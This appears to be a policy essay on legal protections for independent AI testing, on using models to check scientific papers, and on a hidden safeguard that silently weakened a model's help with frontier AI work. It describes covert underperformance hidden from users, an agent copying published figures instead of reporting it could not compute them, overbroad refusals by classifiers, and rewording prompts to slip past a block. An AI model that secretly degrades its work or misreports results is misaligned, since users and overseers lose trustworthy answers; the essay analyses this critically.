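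Running a large model many times for testing also costs the company money. When Perlmutter considered whether the law should let researchers test systems on other companies' servers without permission, she thought this burden could affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services. A safe harbor could address this by limiting the volume of testing or having testers pay for what they use.

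### The law on testing

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, lets a company sue people who enter its computers without authorization or exceed their authorized access, and it makes some violations crimes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not when they misuse parts that are open to them. A tester with a valid account who merely breaks the terms of service therefore faces less risk under this law than before the ruling, though the company can still sue for breach of contract.

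In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind companies. It also defines the research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability," so a study of whether a model discriminates by race might not qualify.

To show that the danger is real, Longpre and colleagues cite *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. This shows that a provider will call such testing hacking when that helps its case. But OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, which is different from suing an academic.

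The safe harbor paper's other legal concern was section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, backed him and asked for the exemption to cover harmful outputs in general. A group of academics, including several who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, also gave their support in writing.

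The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the request was too broad and might even cover disc players with AI in them. They also argued that the real obstacle was the providers' terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to set aside.

Perlmutter agreed with them about the terms and recommended refusal, though she called the research valuable and probably non-infringing. In her view section 1201 didn't forbid the tests in the first place:

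- **New accounts.** Someone who opens another account after a ban is still using valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this doesn't count as breaking through an access control.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often a user can send requests, not whether the user can get in. Software that waits and tries again is obeying the limit.
- **Safeguards.** A refusal or a filter doesn't work like a lock that opens with a password, because countless ordinary requests pass through it. A prompt that gets around it reaches the system the same way as any other prompt.

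She added that an exemption could backfire by implying that people without one were breaking the law. She also quoted the safe harbor paper's own statement that legal protection alone would not stop companies from suspending accounts. If so, an exemption would not have solved the main problem the paper raised.

The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy," according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) took effect on October 28, 2024, and lasts three years, so supporters can try again in the round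 due in 2027.

The petitioners' allies welcomed part of the refusal. Harley Geiger, who had argued the case for the Hacking Policy Council, and Tanvi Chopra wrote in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that researchers threatened under section 1201 could now answer that common testing methods fall outside it. They warned that this was not an exemption. A researcher who breaks encryption to study a model for bias may still be liable, and the computer-crime law applies as before. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the Copyright Office on these rules, disagreed with Perlmutter. It thought that a tester who tricked a model into revealing its hidden instructions would be bypassing an access control, and it supported an exemption.

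Testing whether a model can produce child abuse imagery raises a different problem, because the output itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues asked governments to provide clear rules for these tests and, where appropriate, a safe harbor in criminal law. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize chosen AI developers and child-protection organizations to run them. This resembles the vouching scheme more than a safe harbor based on conduct, since testers need permission before starting. That seems right for material this harmful, though it means good intentions would not protect an independent researcher who lacked authorization.

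### What companies have adopted since

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) soon took the proposal to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, which said that Congress encouraged protections for people who look for security flaws but had done nothing comparable for research on AI safety. The Stanford brief of February 2025 repeated the finding that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Many AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and the brief called their follow-up "uneven." Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave safety researchers any concrete protection.

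*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a larger group led by Longpre, addresses what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes a standard reporting form and rules of conduct for testers, so that companies can reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. It asks providers to open reporting programs that cover far more than security and include a legal safe harbor. It also calls for a shared system that sends reports to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Testers usually tell only one company, so its competitors may stay exposed for months.

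HackerOne has come closest to turning the idea into terms a company can adopt. On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that organizations can use to authorize tests of their AI systems and promise testers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. It covers AI safety and unintended behavior as well as security. The safe harbor is modeled on one for ordinary software that HackerOne introduced in 2022 and that companies have widely adopted, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

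HackerOne's older *Safe Harbor* page partly answers the question of who judges good faith. It excludes research done for extortion, and in a dispute it refers both sides to the common practices of security research. Those practices took years to form. Testers of AI models have fewer common practices to appeal to, since they still disagree about basic matters such as whether to publish the prompts that worked.

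HackerOne's text protects researchers only if the model's owner adopts it, and companies can still choose to offer narrower protection. IBM's safe harbor policy (2025), published a year before HackerOne's text, closely follows the Justice Department's definition and covers people who investigate a "security flaw or vulnerability." OpenAI likewise invites outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and pays for some reports.

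Of the companies in the 2024 comparison, OpenAI moved furthest toward the proposal. It added wording on academic research that year, but it now bans "unsolicited safety testing", so it is unclear how much that wording still protects. Anthropic requires prior authorization, which is further from the proposal because the company alone decides who gets it.

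## The case for letting models examine other researchers' papers

A researcher who asks a model to check a colleague's statistics isn't testing the model, so the bans on jailbreaking and unsolicited safety testing don't apply. Researchers still run into publishers' contracts, confidentiality rules for unpublished manuscripts, and filters triggered by a paper's subject. Some authors also object to what the models produce.

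Science depends on people checking work that isn't theirs. In 2026 the physicists Francesco Sylos Labini and Marco Galoppo reported in Nature that matter has preferred directions on very large scales, which would contradict a basic assumption of cosmology. The cosmologist Till Sawala reanalyzed the data and concluded that the physicists had used the wrong unit of distance and left out the universe's expansion rate, according to the Greek article *Η αμφισβήτηση της αμφισβήτησης της Κοσμολογικής Αρχής*, which draws on Scientific American. The effect disappeared in his corrected analysis.

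Reviewers who approve papers for publication rarely check them in detail. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks them to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Checking after publication is thorough but slow. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects that repeat social science studies by hand have needed hundreds of trained researchers to cover a tiny fraction of the literature. Models could let a few people check far more papers.

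### Finding errors

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table, and another removed flags it judged false. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The NeurIPS average also rose when the researchers ran the checker on only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase.

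The researchers then went through all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. To find out how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. Most of the mistakes it found in the published papers were minor. One of the more serious was in a 2018 paper that gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it held about 0.3 million. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker, which may have made them lenient, but anyone can easily verify a mistake like the wrong dataset size.

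Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to two commercial review tools. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the weakest tool found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures, though a careful human reviewer might have.

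Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test that used 91 real errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about a fifth of them. The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Until someone repeats the test with newer models, Litvak's 71% is a poor guide to what share of serious errors a model would find in ordinary papers.

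### Repeating a study

Researchers usually distinguish reproduction, which means getting the same results from the original data, from replication, which means testing the same claim on new data. Reproduction is easiest when the original code is published. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave data and code from 54 papers to two AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs and reacting to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code answered 93.4% of 221 questions about the findings correctly, and OpenAI's Codex answered 62.1%. Much of the difference came from technical problems, such as missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original author's computer.

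These scores measure the agents, and we can learn little about social science from them, because the researchers chose results that they had already reproduced themselves. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognized all ten. But when the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's score on those tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that it couldn't calculate one. Someone who wants an independent check should therefore keep the published results away from the agent.

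Kohler and colleagues ran a harder test. They took 48 papers that human teams had already reproduced and gave AI agents the data and the description of the methods from each paper, with all the results removed. The agents had to write the analysis code themselves. Depending on the system, 75% to 91% of the coefficients they produced had the same sign (positive or negative) as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". The best system also came within the original margin of error for more than 80% of the coefficients.

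Kohler and colleagues traced many of the mismatches to the papers. One paper didn't explain how its data recorded party membership, and an agent assumed that the code for Democrats was 100 when it was 200. A reader with only the paper would have had to guess too. They used a model to identify the source of each mismatch, and people who checked 49 of its classifications agreed with 33, so the exact share from each source is uncertain.

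An agent can also fail when a paper contains the information it needs. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), described a test in which agents repeated astronomical studies. For one study, the researchers ran 12 reasonable versions of the analysis. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published figure of about 2.70. That version depended on a small correction to the distance measurements. The study's authors had stated the correction, but the agents hadn't grasped why it mattered. The researchers also found that 11 of 13 Nature papers were too ambiguous for them to settle on a single way to repeat the analysis.

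This makes it hard to interpret a large audit by SAI Labs, a company that evaluates research. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reported that SAI Labs had agents check 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Some of the papers with claims the agents didn't reproduce may well be wrong, but others may just be vague, or the agents may have misread them.

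The agents in these tests received no new data and weren't asked to find any. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen et al., 2026) has agents look for new data on 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences. It scores each stage of an attempt separately because agents can do well at one stage and fail at another.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues tested original research, but it also bears on how far to trust an agent that contradicts a human team. Researchers who had written two unpublished NeurIPS submissions let an agent work on the same research questions without seeing their papers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering itself, except that it needed human help with one software bug. The researchers then graded its two papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores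 of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In one of the projects, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". If an agent makes the same leap about somebody else's published result, its user may announce a failed replication when the agent just gave up too early. The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a second run with an OpenAI model ended much the same way.

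### When the paper's topic sets off a filter

A model can't check a paper if a safety classifier blocks the request. A reader commenting on Lambert's post about Fable 5 reported that the model had flagged a question about why so few people had followed up a little-known 2012 paper. The paper was on hierarchical reinforcement learning, a way of training software to divide a task into smaller ones. This is a single anonymous comment with no screenshot, and it doesn't establish which classifier reacted. If it was the one for frontier AI development, the question was well outside its stated target. The system card's examples of that target include the design of specialized chips and systems for training very large models.

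Anthropic has explained that this can happen because its classifiers have what it calls a safety margin, which means a request must look clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A harmless question can therefore be blocked just because it resembles a dangerous one. Requests about papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, may be especially likely to be blocked because these papers often describe how to train and modify language models. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the border between this work and frontier development is "extremely blurry, if it exists at all".

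The loss may be small for someone reading a single paper. Willison noted that the visible fallback Anthropic introduced in June passed flagged questions about AI development to Opus 4.8. That model found 52 of the 100 errors in Litvak's test, which would still help a reader. Fable 5 wasn't in the test, so nobody knows how many more it would have caught.

Blocks do more damage when a researcher is checking thousands of papers for errors. Such a search would normally go through the API, where a script can easily miss a refusal. If the script treats the missing answer as "no errors found", some papers will appear to have fewer errors than they do. Even a script that records refusals will leave gaps, mostly in subjects such as virology and toxicology, so the researcher can't fairly compare error rates in those subjects with those in other fields. The studies described above used papers on AI,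 social science and astronomy, so we can infer little from them about how often biology papers would trigger a block.

The usual argument for allowing these requests is that the paper is already public. That is convincing for a summary, or for a question about whether the controls support the conclusion, but weaker for some error checks. If a published method for making a toxin contains a mistake, a model that corrects it helps anyone who wants to make the toxin. Rebuilding the code from a paper about malicious software could raise the same problem. A provider could reasonably let a model criticize the conclusions of such papers but not repair their methods.

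### Contracts, copyright and confidential manuscripts

A researcher who has the provider's permission may still not have the right to upload the paper. Many articles are available only through contracts between publishers and university libraries. These contracts usually restrict bulk copying, and newer ones often have clauses about AI tools. Litvak avoided this problem by choosing papers with the most permissive open-access licenses. That works for a test, but an auditor who uses only such papers will miss much of the literature.

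Copyright law helps in some places. A 2019 EU directive lets research organizations copy works to analyze them by computer for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers can't take this right away by contract. American researchers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. It is less clear whether either rule covers sending a whole subscription article to an AI company's server.

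The model's output causes fewer problems. Providers try to stop their models from reproducing long passages of copyrighted text, but a critic normally needs only the disputed sentence or equation. Copyright doesn't protect the facts and ideas in a paper, so it is usually lawful to summarize the paper in new words or write new code from its description of the method. The authors' own code may come with license conditions.

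The rules are strictest before publication. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health prohibited its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyze grant applications or write critiques of them. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, tells reviewers not to upload any part of a submitted manuscript to these tools. Reviewers receive these texts in confidence, and uploading them shares them with a company without the authors' consent.

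These rules limit what a reviewer may decide alone, but journals can still adopt a tool and tell authors about it. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add reports from Refine.ink, one of the two commercial tools in the test, to their submission process. Authors can also check their own work first. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to the 2026 machine learning conference, 35% said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments, according to Qazinform.

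### What authors fear

A false accusation can waste a good deal of an author's time and do some harm to their reputation. In November 2026 a project on Casey Handmer's website claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of the errors were the AI's own. The project announced an audit of 50,000 papers, but most of them got only a quick screen for problems such as plagiarism and traces of chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 claims came from a closer look at 659 papers.

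Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims. The first faulted a 2015 paper for saying that simulations of galaxies agreed with observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it. He found the AI's correction barely readable and thought it gave too much weight to a calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey had co-written one of the papers the project cited against the 2015 result, so he had little reason to defend it. He checked too few claims to show what share of the 872 were wrong, but the project's author had published them all as errors before an expert had checked them.

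Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false accusations when someone runs it on enough papers. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of their checker's flags and found that 53 were wrong. If that error rate held across all 2,500 papers, the checker made nearly 2,000 false claims. Some flags also imply misconduct. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «όπλο» κατά των fake news για τον καρκίνο* described a study in The BMJ that used a tool to screen 2.6 million cancer papers for wording typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. The tool flagged more than 250,000. The researchers warned that a flag doesn't prove fraud and that experts should check it. But if the tool wrongly flagged just 1% of the papers it screened, about 26,000 teams would face unfounded suspicion.

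Authors also can't answer criticism as fast as a model can write it. GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 50 for each, and nobody knows how many were right beyond those that matched planted errors. A critic can generate such comments for less than a dollar a paper, but the author may need hours to show that one is wrong. If the author doesn't reply, readers may assume the critic was right.

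The last worry is that unpublished ideas will leak. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript may expose a method its authors spent years on, and they would have no way of finding out. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows that people can study unpublished work responsibly. The manuscripts' authors supplied the questions, the agent never saw the manuscripts, and the team withheld the detailed logs for the paper that wasn't yet public.

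### How critics can meet these objections

The simplest way to prevent false accusations is to have an expert in the field confirm each error before anyone publishes it. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find mistakes in papers with AI, recruits experts to do this. In a good example from Qazinform, the chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that an AI model's predictions of boiling points disagreed with a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original publications, he found that the error was in the database. Such checks take up much of the time the model saves, so the number of available experts limits how many errors a project can responsibly announce.

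Critics can also write to the authors first. The Institute for Replication, which supplied the papers for the study by Kohler and colleagues, talks to the original authors while it checks their work. An email might have settled in a few minutes which code stood for Democrats. Authors shouldn't get a veto, since some will deny a real mistake or never reply. Critics could instead set a deadline, as security researchers do before they publish a flaw. Because nobody can hold 659 such conversations at once, critics would also have to sort their findings.

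Examining only published papers removes most of the worry about leaks. It still burdens authors, but leaving errors uncorrected also does harm. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a search of 2.5 million papers that found invented references in about 2,800 biomedical ones, including 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to set guidelines. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of those papers, and never because of the references. If journals can't keep up with mistakes that anyone can check in a library catalog, they will struggle with thousands of disputed claims about methods.

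### What a provider could change alone

A provider controls its filters, so it could treat a request to judge a published paper differently from a request to carry out the experiment in it. It could also tell the researcher which passage caused a block, and return a clear error through the API so that researchers running large searches don't miscount refusals. For unpublished work, it could promise not to train on uploaded manuscripts and to delete them quickly. A journal might then be more willing to approve the provider's model.

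Funders and publishers would have to release reviewers from promises of confidentiality and change libraries' contracts, because AI providers can't. They could also address the vague methods that Kohler and colleagues found by requiring authors to publish their data and code, but if a paper doesn't explain how the authors labeled their data, only they can supply the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict training on their models' outputs, which is an obstacle for researchers who want to train their own error checker on a commercial model's reviews.

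## The dispute over using models for AI research and for building rival models

A researcher who wants their own tool for finding errors in papers could have a commercial model review a few thousand papers, then train a small open-weight model on the reviews. This method, called distillation, costs little because the small model learns from work the large model has already done. A company can use the same method to catch up with a competitor, so the big providers forbid it when the result would compete with them. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and had Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with building the most advanced AI models, without telling users when this happened. The company ended the secrecy within two days but kept the limit.

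### What the contracts forbid

The rule is split between the usage policies and the terms of service, and the wording of the terms depends on who signs them.

| Contract | What it forbids | Exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI; extracting output automatically | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | Using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | A "Permitted Exception" |
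| Anthropic, individuals | Developing competing products or services, "including to develop or train any" AI model | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | Building a competing product or service, including training competing AI models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google, Gemini API | Developing models that compete with the service; extracting or replicating its components | None |

Anthropic's business clause comes from its Commercial Terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces, and Anthropic uses the same words in its terms for schools. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* are narrower than its earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which forbade people to use its generative AI services to develop any machine learning model. That rule would have covered a spam filter.

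All five clauses depend on the word "compete", but none defines it. An error checker for scientific papers doesn't compete with ChatGPT if judged by its maker's purpose, but it does if judged by what customers might use instead, since people also pay for ChatGPT to check papers. A general chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers would compete by either standard, even if a student built it for a thesis and never charged anyone.

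An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* gave more guidance. It let customers train models that classify or organize data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them to others. It also let customers use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Under that wording, a checker that sorts papers into "probably contains an error" and "probably doesn't" would be allowed, but one that writes reviews probably wouldn't. The student would also lose the exception by posting the classifier online for other scientists to test. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement replaces the list with the defined term "Permitted Exception".

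Anthropic's clause for individuals is ambiguous because it lists training "any" model as an example of developing a competing product, which could mean every model or only competing ones. For distillation, the November usage policy is clear: training any AI model on Claude's outputs requires prior authorization. The student therefore has to ask Anthropic for permission, even to train a tiny classifier on those outputs.

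OpenAI's terms also restrict how the student can collect the reviews. Individuals may not extract output from its services automatically, so a script that copies answers from ChatGPT breaks the terms whatever the answers are for. The API is meant for automated requests, and the business agreement covers it.

The clauses also cover more than training data. Code that ChatGPT writes is output, so a strict reading of OpenAI's ban would cover someone who had ChatGPT debug the training script for a competing model. Under the Services Agreement, customers own their output but still can't use it this way. If they do, they lose the agreement's usual protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI could normally recover no more than the customer had paid it in the previous 12 months, unless the breach was willful. For a small laboratory, that limit might be a few hundred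 dollars, and losing the account would probably do more harm.

Contracts do little to stop a company willing to break them. Anthropic has complained loudly about distillation by Chinese developers, and Fable 5 has a classifier for it. Nathan Lambert questioned the complaint in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. His hypothesis is that the valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, that jailbreaks can extract it, and that a company could fully prevent this only by making its model less intelligent. If the Chinese companies are just paying for ordinary answers, he has little sympathy for American companies that want the government to act. He also thinks researchers would be more sympathetic to Anthropic if it published more of the facts.

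### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation openly passed requests to Opus 4.8. Deep in the 319-page system card, Anthropic described a different safeguard for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The card's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of specialized chips. According to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Fable 5 would answer such requests itself but less effectively, without notifying the user.

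The card gave three examples of how Anthropic could do this:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- With **steering vectors**, the company adds chosen numbers to the model's internal activations while it works, which pushes its answers toward or away from a certain behavior.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The company can then switch the small part on for some requests only.

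Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, though this average is a poor guide to the effect on any one laboratory.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* described the first version of the safeguard as a secret switch to a less capable model, but the card ruled that out. A researcher could have checked for a switch by comparing suspicious answers with those of Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, but could not check for a weakened Fable 5 in the same way because researchers had no unweakened copy.

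Anthropic's revised card still includes a passage about the first version of the safeguard in section 7.6, part of the chapter on model welfare, which considers whether a model might have interests that deserve moral concern. Early prototypes made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning, and the company observed what it calls apparent distress. It says the version it launched caused no more apparent distress than having no safeguard. Anthropic also gave its models internal documents on the safeguard and then interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The model preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some concerns about it.

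People disagree about whether a model can be distressed, and the company reports its own measurements without giving figures. The reasoning failures matter to researchers either way, because they suggest that the prototypes did more than withhold a few facts about chip design. It isn't clear from section 7.6 how much worse the answers became in the version people used.

### From protest to reversal

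The criticism began within hours. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the model would "secretly degrade its IQ". Elie Bakouch, who works on AI training at the startup Prime Intellect, called this lying to the user. Willison believed Anthropic had never announced this kind of silent intervention before, and he found the justification "pretty science-fiction". Goldman reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with the company.

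On June 10 Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. The revised system card, dated June 11, describes the same visible fallback as in the other fields. On June 12, before researchers had much time to try the new version, a government order took the whole model offline.

Anthropic also said it had hidden the limit so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It reasoned that people can learn from a visible block which requests trigger it, then reword a request until it gets through. To resist this, a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, while a hidden one can be narrower because it gives no such feedback.

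Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, quotes a user who said Fable 5 helped with his research on how models work internally as long as he kept writing "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve". Mowshowitz thinks the user was probably joking, but a developer who wanted to get around the block could test wordings the same way.

Researchers now get a notice, but Anthropic warned that the new design would flag more requests by mistake. The 0.03% estimate was for the previous design. API users who think their request was wrongly flagged can submit an appeal form.

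### Why a hidden limit spoils an experiment

A researcher knows when a model has refused a task, but if the model does the task badly without warning, the researcher gets an invalid result that looks valid.

When a safeguard is visible, readers and testers can take it into account when judging a model's score. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, and that 20.9% of the attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Readers can therefore tell that Fable 5's score is partly the work of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, without those safeguards, scored 88%. Testers can also count the blocked tasks separately, as Vals AI did when it published two sets of scores.

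Suppose a university group wants to know whether Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at speeding up the training of large models, and gives both the same 200 problems. Under the first design, the safeguard might have weakened Fable's answers to 60 of them. The group would find little difference between the models and might report that progress in this field had stalled, when in fact Anthropic's safeguard had lowered Fable's score. More problems of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error always lowers the score and so doesn't average out. It also affects only the subject under study.

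A comparison of prompts would fail for a similar reason. If one wording triggered the safeguard and another didn't, the second would seem to produce better reasoning. Another laboratory might not be able to repeat the finding, because Anthropic planned to keep adjusting how it detected such requests.

The damage extends to people whose requests never triggered the safeguard. Someone who follows Fable's advice on a training run and gets nowhere has to wonder whether the idea or the advice was bad. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that many more users would have suspected sabotage than the safeguard affected. If 3% of requests leave users worried about sabotage, he writes, that is far worse than openly moving 0.3% of them to a weaker model. His percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for research. A scientist could not have shown that an experiment was outside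 the 0.03%, because only Anthropic could see which requests were in it.

Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answer in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But a model's training affects everyone who sends it the same request, so testers can measure its effects as part of the model's behavior. Fable's hidden safeguard changed the model for particular requests, so testers were sometimes studying a different system without knowing it.

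Lambert saw the secrecy as a failure of alignment and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". The system card assesses the danger that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, yet Anthropic's hidden safeguard itself made the model less useful for such research. Mowshowitz also noticed this tension. The two cases differ because Anthropic chose this limit and disclosed that it existed, but an affected developer would have had trouble telling them apart.

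Few people defended the secrecy once Anthropic had dropped it. Lambert had asked in his first post why the company didn't just use a classifier to downgrade these requests. Two days later it did, but he still objected to the restriction itself.

### Anthropic's reasons for the limit

Anthropic gives two reasons in section 1.5 of the revised card. The first is a safety concern, raised in its February 2026 risk report, about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. Anthropic says in the card that it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

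The second reason is that a contract restrains only those who respect it. The terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but if Anthropic relied on them alone, dishonest developers would get Fable's help while honest ones went without it. Mowshowitz adds that the company later named foreign adversaries as the main target. Terms of service and account bans have little effect on them.

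The enforcement argument is sound, but it assumes that the ban itself is justified. That justification has to come from the safety argument, and the same system card suggests that the danger is modest for now. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The company could answer that a model may greatly help a competitor long before it can replace research staff. The case for the limit would then rest on that smaller effect, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much faster a rival would move with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8.

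Some evidence suggests that the difference is large. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test based on real changes to open-source software, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. These are general programming tasks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for work on AI. But the scores suggest that someone moved to Opus loses a lot of capability, which makes the limit more effective against rivals and more of a burden on everyone else it affects.

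### Safety measure or market protection

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His point was that a company gives people a reason to doubt its warning about a danger when its remedy also holds back competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Ball later thought that Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

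Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may have had both motives but doesn't think it matters much. He thinks a company has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from building frontier models with its best product, even if those reasons are purely commercial. He also argues that critics should compare Fable 5 with having only Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was never going to release Fable 5 without safeguards, and people who hit the limit still get Opus 4.8.

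This is a good answer to a customer who feels cheated, but a weaker one to Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected to the limit's effect on the balance of power. He wrote that Anthropic lets itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who try, so that as the frontier moves, the leader's advantage over everyone else grows. Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, had been saying for months that this was where things were heading. Making the safeguard visible did not address this objection, because a rival that gets a notice is held back just as much.

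Howard's argument is strongest against Anthropic's stated worry about "the overall pace of AI development", because a company with that worry could also slow its own work. Days before the release, Anthropic said in an essay that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, the company would not pause alone, since that might let the least cautious developers catch up. This position is consistent if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but outsiders have to trust the company's opinion of itself, and the limit makes it harder for them to build anything that could compete with Anthropic.

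But Howard's argument doesn't show that sharing the model would be safer. If Anthropic's fear is justified, giving every developer the same help would reduce the imbalance but also speed up the least cautious ones. Whether the imbalance or the speedup is worse depends on how dangerous the next models will be and how far Anthropic can be trusted with a lead. Neither Howard nor Anthropic offers a way to measure these.

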